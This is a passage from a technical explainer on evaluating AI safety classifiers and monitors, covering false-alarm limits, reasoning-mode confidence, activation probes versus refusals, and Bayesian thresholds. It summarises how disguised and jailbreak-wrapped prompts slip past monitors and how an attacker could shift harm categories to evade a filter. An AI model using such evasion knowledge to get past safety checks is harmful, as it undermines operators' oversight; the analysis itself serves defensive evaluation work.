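- five general language models (Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion)
- three models built to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1)
- two sizes of Lynx, a model trained to spot answers that a source document doesn't support

They also fine-tuned the larger Llama model as a safety classifier on examples with written reasoning. The safety tests used eight public data sets. ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and AegisSafetyTest supplied prompts; HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest supplied answers; and WildGuardTest supplied both. They used six more data sets to test the detection of unsupported answers.

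The fine-tuned safety classifier had these averages:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Caught at 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Caught at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Caught at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Caught at 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Someone choosing by accuracy would turn reasoning on and, at a 1% false-alarm limit, would lose about two thirds of the detections. The reasoning classifier has higher accuracy because accuracy is measured at the default threshold of 0.5, where that classifier flags 15.3% of harmless cases. In this case, someone choosing by the area under the curve would have correctly left reasoning off.

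For the smaller Lynx model, the area under the curve would also have been misleading. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% and its area from 0.843 to 0.876, but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 46.5% to 35.4%. The curves with and without reasoning cross at a false-alarm rate between 3% and 5%.

Reasoning lowered detection rates on safety data much more in some models than in others. At the 1% false-alarm limit, turning reasoning on lowered the detection rate by 18 to 24 percentage points in the three models built to reason, but by only about 2 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the Llama's detection rate without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0% and lowered its rate with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%. Much of the gap between 13.8% and 40.0% therefore comes from this particular fine-tuning.

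Chegini and colleagues calculated a detection rate for each data set and then averaged the rates, weighting them by data set size. The averages are a fair way to compare the two modes, but a deployed filter would have one threshold for all its traffic, and any single threshold is unlikely to reproduce them.

#### Why the detection rate falls

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarized confidence. With reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier gave most inputs a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it misclassified. Its scores were more moderate without reasoning, and its mistakes tended to be less confident.

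To see how this happens, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each token and measured the verdict probability at that point. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because false alarms are by definition harmless cases that ended with a high score. The comparison of scores with and without reasoning is more convincing because it includes all the cases.

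Polarization, which pushes scores toward 0 or 1, doesn't lower the detection rate if the scores stay in the same order. The rate falls when harmless cases move up among the highest-scoring harmful ones. On HarmBench, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning caught 89.0% of harmful answers at its default threshold, but it also flagged 44.1% of harmless ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught no harmful answers, because so many harmless answers had top scores that the threshold had to be set above the score of every harmful answer.

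Detection rates were lower when a model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 than when scores were taken from its verdict probabilities. With QwQ-32B at a 1% false-alarm rate, the stated numbers gave an average detection rate of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for the probabilities. The stated numbers detected nothing on BeaverTails, HarmBench or SafeRLHF in either mode, even though they ranked cases in much the same order as the probabilities did, with average rank correlations above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the poor results to the coarse scale, on which many cases tie.

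#### Combining the two modes

The simplest remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. A harmless case then needs a high score in both modes to cause a false alarm. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Averaging the scores raised detection to 79.2%.

On the safety data, the gains were smaller and less regular.

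| Model, safety data, 1% limit | With reasoning | Without | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging beat both modes for three of the five models, by less than 2 points each time, but for the other two it did worse than turning reasoning off. It also requires paying for the reasoning. An operator with a 1% false-alarm limit can get most of the benefit at a lower cost by turning reasoning off. Averaging makes more sense for an operator who also cares about accuracy at the default threshold.

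Chegini and colleagues also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's detection rate with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Shifting every score equally would not change the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the instruction must have changed which prompts scored highest. At the 1% false-alarm limit, the detection rate with reasoning and this instruction was still lower than without reasoning.

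### Matching a monitor to the model's own refusals

A chatbot's refusals are a kind of detector. The chatbot refuses some harmful requests and some harmless ones, so it has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, with no threshold to adjust. Comparing it with a monitor at the monitor's default threshold would be unfair, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, avoided this problem by adjusting the monitor for each chatbot until it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the chatbot refused. They then compared the share of harmful prompts each caught.

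The study tested 15 open models from four developers and 38 ways of reading harm from a model's activations. The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. The harmful prompts used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. Some harmless prompts had the same kind of wrapper, while others contained an alarming word, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

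The test needed reworded prompts because every activation monitor had an area under the curve of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from familiar sources, and those scores were too high to distinguish the monitors. On the reworded prompts, the median model refused 4.5% of harmless requests and 32% of harmful ones.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median over models) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
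| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Its designers read them at the last token of the user's request. In that position it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's refusals did in 13 of the 15 models and beat them in none. Moving the same calculation to the last formatting token before the reply put it ahead in 12 models and behind in none, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. (The gain is smaller than the gap in the table because it is the median of the differences within each model.)

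#### Where the gain comes from

Matching the false-alarm rates also lets the researchers split the gain into two parts:

gain = (1 − *r*) × *a* − *r* × (1 − *b*)

Here *r* is the share of harmful prompts the model refused, *a* is the share of answered prompts that the monitor flagged, and *b* is the share of refused prompts that it flagged. For the better version of Latent Guard, the medians are *r* = 0.32, *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.94. The monitor gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, by flagging prompts the model answered, and loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, by missing some the model refused.

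Some of those "answered" prompts were refused, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

Just before the reply, the model's activations also reflect what it is about to do. Mishra and colleagues tested for this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. If a monitor's scores depend only on the request, they should not follow each model's choice on these prompts. The scores of the monitors that clearly beat the refusals did follow those choices. These monitors were mostly detecting the model's inclination to refuse, including when it nearly refused, so they can miss the same disguised requests that the model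 misses.

A monitor run alongside refusals adds protection only on prompts the model answers, so detections on those prompts are more useful to an operator than total detections. Of the harmful prompts the model answered, the better version of Latent Guard flagged 18%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 19%, and a score based on the model's first word flagged 6%. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model, so its output doesn't depend on whether the chatbot refuses.

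#### Exceptions

The results depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues used only harmless prompts with alarming words, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind beat the refusals by about 50 percentage points in detection rate. But at that threshold, the linear probe read at the end of the request flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 4% for the refusals. The probe had learned to ignore alarming words but not jailbreak wrappers.

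How activation monitors compare with model refusals also depends on the choice of harmful prompts. Models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests that came with persuasive arguments, and most monitors caught more than that. Models refused 64.8% of harmful requests altered with slang, misspellings and similar changes, and most monitors that read the end of the request caught fewer. One commercial classifier that judges prompts against a written definition of harm beat both the monitors and the refusals, but it requires an extra call for every prompt.

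The threshold for a typical model is set using about 24 harmless prompts, so small differences between monitors mean little. The ranking could also change at false-alarm limits much stricter than 4.5%.

### Fixing the detection rate instead

An evaluator can instead fix the detection rate and report the false-alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues note that research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike a model's training data, commonly reports the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. To calculate this, the evaluator sorts the harmful cases by score, sets the threshold low enough to flag 95% of them, and finds the share of harmless cases above it.

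Both measures come from the same ROC curve, but they can rank detectors differently. In the equal-area example, Detector A catches far more harmful cases than Detector B at a 1% false-alarm rate. But to catch 95% of harmful cases, A would have to flag 75% of harmless ones, compared with 43% for B.

Fixing the detection rate works better when a miss cannot be corrected later and a false alarm has minor consequences. This applies to the first stage of Anthropic's filter, because a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second stage. A designer can decide how many harmful exchanges the first stage may miss and then measure how much traffic it sends to the second stage. A limit on false alarms is more natural for the final decision to refuse.

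A target detection rate is harder to maintain after deployment than a target false-alarm rate. Its threshold depends on the harmful cases in the test set, which are usually scarce, and attackers look for requests unlike them. A filter set to catch 95% of last year's jailbreaks may catch far fewer of this year's. Harmless traffic also changes, but an operator has plenty of it to measure, and most of the people who send it aren't trying to fool the filter.

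## Detectors built on likelihood ratios and detectors built on priors

An operator who limits false alarms to 1% needs the detector that catches the largest share of harmful cases within that limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933) derived the form of this detector in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, though their subject was testing scientific hypotheses. A designer can also start from how common harmful cases are and how serious each kind of error is, and look for the detector with the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem turns a prior probability into a posterior one.

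Let *D* be the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and π the base rate. The two design problems are then:

- Neyman-Pearson: make *D* as large as possible while keeping *F* ≤ α.
- Bayes: make π × (1 − *D*) × *C*(miss) + (1 − π) × *F* × *C*(alarm) as small as possible, where *C*(miss) and *C*(alarm) are the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

If the designer knows exactly how harmful and harmless cases are distributed, both problems lead to the same ranking of cases, and only the threshold differs. The ranking can also differ when a classifier has to learn from examples.

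### Spending a false-alarm budget

Both solutions use the likelihood ratio. For an observation *x*, such as a prompt or a set of activations, it is

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | harmless).

Suppose prompts come in only four kinds, with these invented frequencies:

| Kind of prompt | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
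| 2 | 20% | 0.4% | 50 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.0% | 40 |
| 4 | 10% | 98.5% | 0.1 |

TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC*, a set of course notes, compares designing a detector to shopping on a budget, where the budget is the allowed false-alarm rate. The best detector flags the kinds of prompts with the highest likelihood ratios first, because the likelihood ratio is the detection rate a kind of prompt adds divided by the false-alarm rate it adds.

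With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the designer first flags kinds 1 and 2, which catches half of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Flagging a random half of the kind 3 prompts as well raises the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 70%. A designer who started with kind 3 because it is the most common kind of harmful prompt would reach the limit with that kind alone and catch only 40% of harmful prompts.

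### Why no other rule does better

The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that this plan is always the best one. For any limit α, no rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α catches more harmful cases than the rule that flags the highest likelihood ratios. Neyman and Pearson's proof compares that rule with an arbitrary competitor:

1. Let the ratio rule flag every case with a likelihood ratio above *t*, where *t* makes its false-alarm rate exactly α. Let the rival be any other rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α.
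2. Set aside the cases that both rules flag, because they add the same amount to each rule's rates.
3. Cases that only the ratio rule flags have likelihood ratios above *t*, so their share of harmful traffic is at least *t* times their share of harmless traffic.
4. Cases that only the rival flags have likelihood ratios of *t* or less, so their share of harmful traffic is at most *t* times their share of harmless traffic.
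5. The rival raises no more false alarms than the ratio rule. The cases that only the rival flags therefore make up no more of the harmless traffic than the cases that only the ratio rule flags.
6. Putting these together, the cases that only the ratio rule flags contain at least as much of the harmful traffic as the cases that only the rival flags. The ratio rule's detection rate is therefore at least as high.

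If many cases tie at the threshold, the designer may have to flag a random share of them to reach α exactly, as with kind 3 above.

The proof doesn't use the base rate. But the lemma only covers comparisons between rules that use the same observations, so a designer can't use it to choose between reading a prompt's text and reading the model's activations. It also requires the true likelihood ratio, which nobody has for real prompts.

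### The Bayes threshold

The Bayes solution follows from looking at one case at a time. Suppose that, after observing *x*, the posterior probability of harm is *p*. Flagging the case costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(alarm) on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *C*(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C*(alarm) / *C*(miss).

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds on the left are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

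*p* / (1 − *p*) = [π / (1 − π)] × *L*(*x*).

Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule: flag when

*L*(*x*) > [(1 − π) / π] × [*C*(alarm) / *C*(miss)].

The threshold rises when harm is rarer and falls when misses are more serious. If both errors are equally serious, the rule flags a case when harm is more likely than not. This most-probable-class rule makes the fewest total errors, so it has the highest accuracy. Accuracy is a poor goal when harm is rare, because a classifier that flags nothing is already very accurate.

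When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, it can make sense to flag a case that is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any case with a posterior probability of harm above 1 in 1,001. The threshold can also vary from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so it should use a lower threshold for larger payments. A safety classifier with a separate threshold for each category of harm is a rough version of this.

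The derivation assumes that correct verdicts have no cost. If they have costs, TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* replaces each error's cost with the difference between the cost of the wrong verdict and the cost of the right one. Elkan warns that people often get these differences wrong. In a well-known data set on German bank loans, the published costs are 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one. A refused loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether the borrower is good or bad, so the two costs should be equal. The profit lost by refusing a good borrower should instead appear as a benefit of approving the loan.

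### One curve, four thresholds

An example with known distributions shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The area under the ROC curve is 0.983. The likelihood ratio at a score of *x* is

*L*(*x*) = exp(3*x* − 4.5),

which rises with *x*, so any threshold on the ratio is also a threshold on the score.

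| Rule | Flag if ratio exceeds | Flag if score exceeds | Detection rate | False alarms per million harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class, base rate 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 66,800 |
| Lowest cost, base rate 1 in 10,000, a miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 10.0 | 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 |
| 1% limit on false alarms | 11.9 | 2.33 | 75% | 10,000 |
| Most probable class, base rate 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 4.57 | 6% | 2 |

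All four rules use the same detector. Changing only the assumed base rate reduces the share of harmful cases that the most-probable-class rule catches from 93% to 6%. With a realistic penalty for misses, the Bayes rule has a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, close to the 1% limit.

The two designs rank cases the same way for any pair of distributions, because at a fixed base rate the posterior always rises with the likelihood ratio. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, work through an example with many normally distributed measurements whose spread and correlations are the same in both classes. Both designs then score a case with the same weighted sum of the measurements. Neyman and Pearson (1928) noted that starting from prior probabilities produced tests "very nearly equivalent" to their own, and granted that some people might find that approach more logical.

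The ROC curve also shows how the two designs correspond. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood-ratio threshold there, as the TU Berlin notes prove. At the 1% limit in the example, the slope is 11.9, so a small increase in the false-alarm rate raises the detection rate by about 12 times as much. The Bayes rule sets its threshold at the point beyond which the harm from additional false alarms would outweigh the benefit of additional detections. The cost lines that some evaluators draw on ROC plots are based on the same idea.

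### The class mix in a trained score

Most classifiers learn to output the probability that a case is harmful, rather than estimating separate distributions for harmful and harmless cases. This probability depends on what fraction of the training examples were harmful. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts has in effect learned a prior of 50%.

If the base rate in deployment is different, the designer can correct the output without retraining. Elkan and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, both derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. For two classes, it is simplest in log odds:

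new log odds = old log odds + log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of harmful cases in training and π′ is the share in deployment. Going from an even mix to 1 in 10,000 shifts every output by log(1/9,999) = −9.21. An output of 0.99 then becomes about 1%, and an output of 0.9999 becomes 50%.

The correction changes what the scores mean, but it shifts every case by the same amount, so the order of the cases, the ROC curve and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate stay the same. An evaluator who sets the threshold from harmless cases can therefore skip it. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 needs it, because 0.5 is the right threshold only if the training mix matches the traffic and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

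The correction assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in deployment as they did in training, but attackers try to make harmful cases look different.

Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown base rate from unlabeled traffic. Their method starts with the base rate in the training data, uses it to correct every output, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new base rate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. In a simulation with a network trained on an even mix, the method estimated a true base rate of 10% as 14.7% on average. Correcting the outputs with this method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate. Even a far smaller error would be too large for a safety classifier, because when the base rate is 1 in 10,000, an error of a tenth of a percentage point is ten times the base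 rate itself.

### Does a natural training mix help?

Elkan advises designers to train on the data without changing the class mix, then move the threshold. He argues that changing the mix makes little difference to the standard learning methods he examined. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a designer who keeps the threshold at 0.5 would have to discard 999 of every 1,000 harmless examples, while one who moves the threshold can keep them all. Elkan mentions an exception for rare classes, where a common method of pruning decision trees can reduce the tree until it gives every case the same result and can no longer rank them.

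Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan. The original model had missed many unsafe prompts there because of local slang and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. They trained one version on data that were 7.2% unsafe, which they regard as the natural mix, and another on data that were half unsafe. They tested both versions on the same 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts.

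| Training data | Training examples | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms | Area under the precision curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% unsafe | 16,267 | 125 of 133 | 1 of 532 | 0.970 |
| Half unsafe | 2,336 | 128 of 133 | 5 of 532 | 0.950 |

(The counts follow from the published rates. The last column is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate.)

Chu and colleagues conclude that training on the natural mix helps the model control false alarms. The counts alone don't show this, because raising the threshold would have the same effect. Training on 7.2% unsafe data should lower every log odds by 2.56 compared with training on an even mix. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 is then like raising the balanced model's threshold to 0.93. That would cut both false alarms and detections, and the model trained on the natural mix does have fewer of both.

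The area under the precision curve is better evidence because, on the same test set, it depends only on the order of the scores. The natural version also had higher precision at most detection rates. This suggests that it ranks prompts better, but the class mix may not be the cause. Both training sets had roughly 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the natural one had about 13 times as many safe prompts as the other, which could easily improve the ranking.

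A third version supports this reading. It was also half unsafe, but it had only 1,078 examples because it left out prompts written by a language model. It caught 130 unsafe prompts and raised 9 false alarms, compared with 5 for the other balanced version, even though the two had almost the same class mix.

A fairer comparison would train on sets of equal size and report detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, using many more safe prompts. With 532 safe prompts, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.2%.

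The "natural" mix of safe and unsafe prompts is also partly a choice, because Chu and colleagues assembled their data to resemble the unsafe share in ToxicChat. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts came from the language model. One of their sources was a set of 21,012 messages to a real Taiwanese assistant. After automated screening, annotators found only 48 unsafe prompts in it, or about 0.2%, though the screening may have missed some.

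### Kinds of harm have priors too

Neyman and Pearson's lemma compares one distribution of harmless cases with one distribution of harmful cases. Safety classifiers look for many kinds of harm at once, and the harmful distribution is a mixture of them. The likelihood ratio is then a weighted sum:

*L*(*x*) = *w*₁*L*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*L*₂(*x*) + …

Each *L*ᵢ compares one kind of harm with harmless traffic, and each weight *w*ᵢ is that kind's share of all harmful cases. These weights are priors, so a designer who doesn't guess how common harm is overall must still guess the mix of harms.

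Suppose a detector has two independent scores, one for requests about chemical weapons and one for requests about cyberattacks. Each score is normally distributed, with mean 3 for its own kind of harmful request and mean 0 for all other prompts. With false alarms limited to 1%, the designer could flag a prompt if its chemical weapons score exceeds 2.33, ignoring the other score, or flag it if either score exceeds 2.57.

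| Rule | Chemical requests caught | Cyber requests caught | Overall if 95% are chemical | Overall if half are chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry score only | 75% | 1% | 71% | 38% |
| Either score | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The chemistry score alone is better if more than about 89% of harmful requests concern chemical weapons; otherwise, the combined rule is better. Changing the threshold cannot turn one rule into the other, because they rank prompts differently. The testers' mix of harmful cases also acts as a prior, even if unintentionally, and so affects published detection rates.

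The weights don't matter when one rule is best against every alternative. In the earlier example with a single score, the best threshold for a 1% limit would stay at 2.33 if the harmful mean moved from 3 to 2 or 5. Neyman and Pearson show that, in such cases, even knowing the alternatives' exact prior probabilities could not improve the rule. They also give a simple case where no single rule is best against every alternative. The same would happen here if harmful scores could lie either above or below the harmless average.

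### Training for a low false-alarm rate

Ordinary training can also produce a ranking that is not the best one at a low false-alarm rate. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, write the usual training goal as minimizing the sum of the two error rates, each weighted by the share of its class. This sum is an average over all the data, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm limit depends heavily on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless cases, which make up only 0.5% of a balanced training set. A model of limited size can often reduce its average loss more by improving its scores on other cases.

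This problem comes from limited models and limited data, since a model that learned the true posterior for every case would also get the top of the ranking right. Common loss functions penalize confident mistakes heavily, so training does put some weight on harmless cases with high scores. Even so, the choice of training method can affect the top of the ranking much more than the ranking as a whole, as it did for Llorente-Saguer's probes.

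Neyman-Pearson classification builds the false-alarm limit into the classifier's design. The goal is the lowest miss rate among classifiers whose false-alarm rate is at most α, and researchers have pursued it in two ways.

Rigollet and Tong apply the false-alarm limit during training. They look for the weighted vote among a collection of simple classifiers that minimizes a smooth measure of misses, subject to a limit on the same measure of false alarms. Because training data are only a sample, they tighten the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the number of harmless examples grows. The margin is so cautious that, with ten simple classifiers, a common loss function and 95% confidence, it uses up an entire 1% limit unless there are more than about 1.9 million harmless examples.

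Tong and colleagues describe a simpler method that works with any classifier that produces a score. The designer trains the classifier in the usual way, then sets the threshold on harmless cases kept out of training, using a rule that limits the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds α. This controls false alarms but doesn't change how the classifier ranks cases, so a designer who wants more detections at a 1% false-alarm rate still has to improve the score.

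Researchers in this field usually limit the rate of the more serious error. Tong and colleagues, in their example of cancer diagnosis, limit missed cancers. Safety evaluations instead limit false alarms, even though one missed request for help with a weapon may do far more damage than one wrongly refused question. This is mainly because almost all traffic is harmless, so each percentage point of false alarms affects a great many people.

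### Designing for the worst base rate

A designer who knows the loss for each outcome but not the base rate can use the minimax rule, which minimizes the highest expected loss across all base rates. Saerens and colleagues describe it as the Bayes rule for the least favorable prior, the base rate at which the best rule's expected loss is highest.

In the two-normals example, if a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the least favorable base rate is about 16% and the minimax threshold is −0.24. With that threshold, the detector misses only 0.06% of harmful cases but flags about 60% of harmless ones. The table gives the average loss per case, counting each false alarm as 1.

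| Rule | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.10 | 100 |
| 1% limit on false alarms | 0.035 | 25 |
| Minimax | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The minimax rule is designed to have the same expected loss at every base rate. When only 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, however, that loss is six times the loss from having no filter, because the rule is set for a much higher rate of harmful requests.

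The rule becomes more sensible if the designer can set an upper bound on the base rate. If at most 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, that becomes the worst allowed base rate, and the threshold rises to 1.50. The detector then catches 93% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. That rate is still too high for a filter that refuses requests, but it might suit one that sends them for a second check.

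Minimax reasoning is more useful for kinds of harm than for the base rate. An attacker who discovers that a filter uses only the chemistry score can switch to cyberattacks and get 99% of requests through. The attacker gains nothing by switching if the filter uses the combined rule, but that rule's detection rate on chemical requests is 8 percentage points lower.

### Reporting the ratio and leaving the prior to the user

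Speaker recognition systems, which judge whether two recordings are of the same person, can keep the evidence separate from the prior. The system reports a likelihood ratio, and the user supplies the prior and the weights for misses and false alarms. In a 2012 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, participants submitted likelihood ratios instead of the yes-or-no verdicts previously required. The organizers scored these ratios under two settings of the priors and error weights.

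Forensic scientists have another reason for dividing the work this way. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) explains that the expert handles the likelihood ratio, while the legal process sets the prior odds and the decision threshold. A voice expert has no special knowledge of how likely the defendant was to be guilty before anyone heard the recording.

Developers of safety classifiers could do the same. Subtracting the log odds of harm in the training data from a classifier's output log odds gives an estimate of the log likelihood ratio. If the training data is evenly split between harmful and harmless examples, its log odds are zero and no subtraction is needed. Each operator could then combine the reported ratio with the rate of harmful requests on its own service. A ratio of 1,000 means a 9% chance of harm on a service where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and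 a 91% chance on one where 1 in 100 is.

The reported likelihood ratios would have to be accurate, and large ones are hard to check. A ratio of about 1,000 should occur 1,000 times as often among harmful cases as among harmless ones. If 10% of harmful cases score in that range, only 1 in 10,000 harmless cases should, so a test with a few thousand harmless prompts might contain none that score that high. Even an accurate ratio still involves priors, because it depends on the developer's mix of harms and on what counts as ordinary harmless traffic. For example, a chemistry tutor's users send different harmless questions from a bank's.

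### The judgment behind a limit

A designer who sets a limit on false alarms doesn't have to know the base rate, which helps when that rate is unknown or disputed. Radar engineers rarely know how likely a target is, as the TU Berlin notes point out, so their receivers keep adjusting the threshold to hold the false-alarm rate constant while the background noise changes. Tong and colleagues add that a limit is also the more natural choice when people can't agree on the costs of errors or find it morally unacceptable to assign them.

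The guarantee also holds when the base rate changes. Neyman and Pearson thought of a test as a rule of behavior that would limit how often someone was wrong in the long run, without establishing whether any particular hypothesis was true. In a second paper that year, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, they asked which statements would hold whatever the prior probabilities were. A limit on the false-alarm rate holds regardless of the priors because that rate doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are.

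But whoever chooses the limit also makes a judgment about costs. At a 1% limit in the two-normals example, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 11.9. The Bayes formula gives the cost ratio that would make this the best threshold:

| Base rate | False alarms that one miss must be worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 838 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 84,000 |

Two operators with the same detector and the same 1% limit may therefore be weighing misses against false alarms very differently. An operator who keeps the limit fixed while the base rate changes is also changing that implied weighting. Suppose an operator thinks a miss is as bad as 838 false alarms, and an attack raises the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The best response under that weighting is to lower the threshold, which raises the share of harmful requests caught from 75% to 93% and the false-alarm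 rate from 1% to 6%.

In practice, the operator might not notice the attack, because it would raise the share of all traffic flagged only from 1.01% to 1.07%, and an ordinary change in harmless traffic could do the same. A threshold that follows the estimated base rate could therefore react to noise. A fixed limit avoids this but responds too little to a real attack.

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator rather than claiming that mathematics could settle it. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals would be.

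For published evaluations, a limit on false alarms is better, because readers will use the detector at different base rates and weigh misses against false alarms differently. An operator setting a live threshold usually knows more about both. Even if they know the base rate only to within a factor of ten, they can work out roughly how many false alarms one miss would have to be worth to justify the threshold, and judge whether they could defend that number.

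## How the base rate decides what an alarm is worth

An operator who has set a threshold also needs to know how likely an alarm is to be correct. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, measures this and depends heavily on the base rate.

### From detection rate to precision

With π, *D* and *F* again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate, correct flags make up π*D* of all traffic and false alarms make up (1 − π)*F*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

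precision = π*D* / [π*D* + (1 − π)*F*].

Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives a simpler formula in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (*D* / *F*).

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged case is harmful equal the prior odds multiplied by *D*/*F*, the likelihood ratio of a flag.

If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, the odds start at 1 to 9,999.

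| False-alarm rate | *D*/*F* | Precision | False alarms per harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.05% | 1,800 | 15% | 5.6 |
| 0.009% | 10,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.001% | 90,000 | 90% | 0.1 |

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.009%, slightly below the base rate. Catching every harmful exchange at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would almost double precision.

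Precision is an average over all flagged cases, and those just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than the rest. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the detector catches 75% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, so *D*/*F* is 75. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is only 11.9. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flagged case has a 0.7% chance of being harmful on average, but one just above the threshold has a 0.1% chance.

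### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare its target is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

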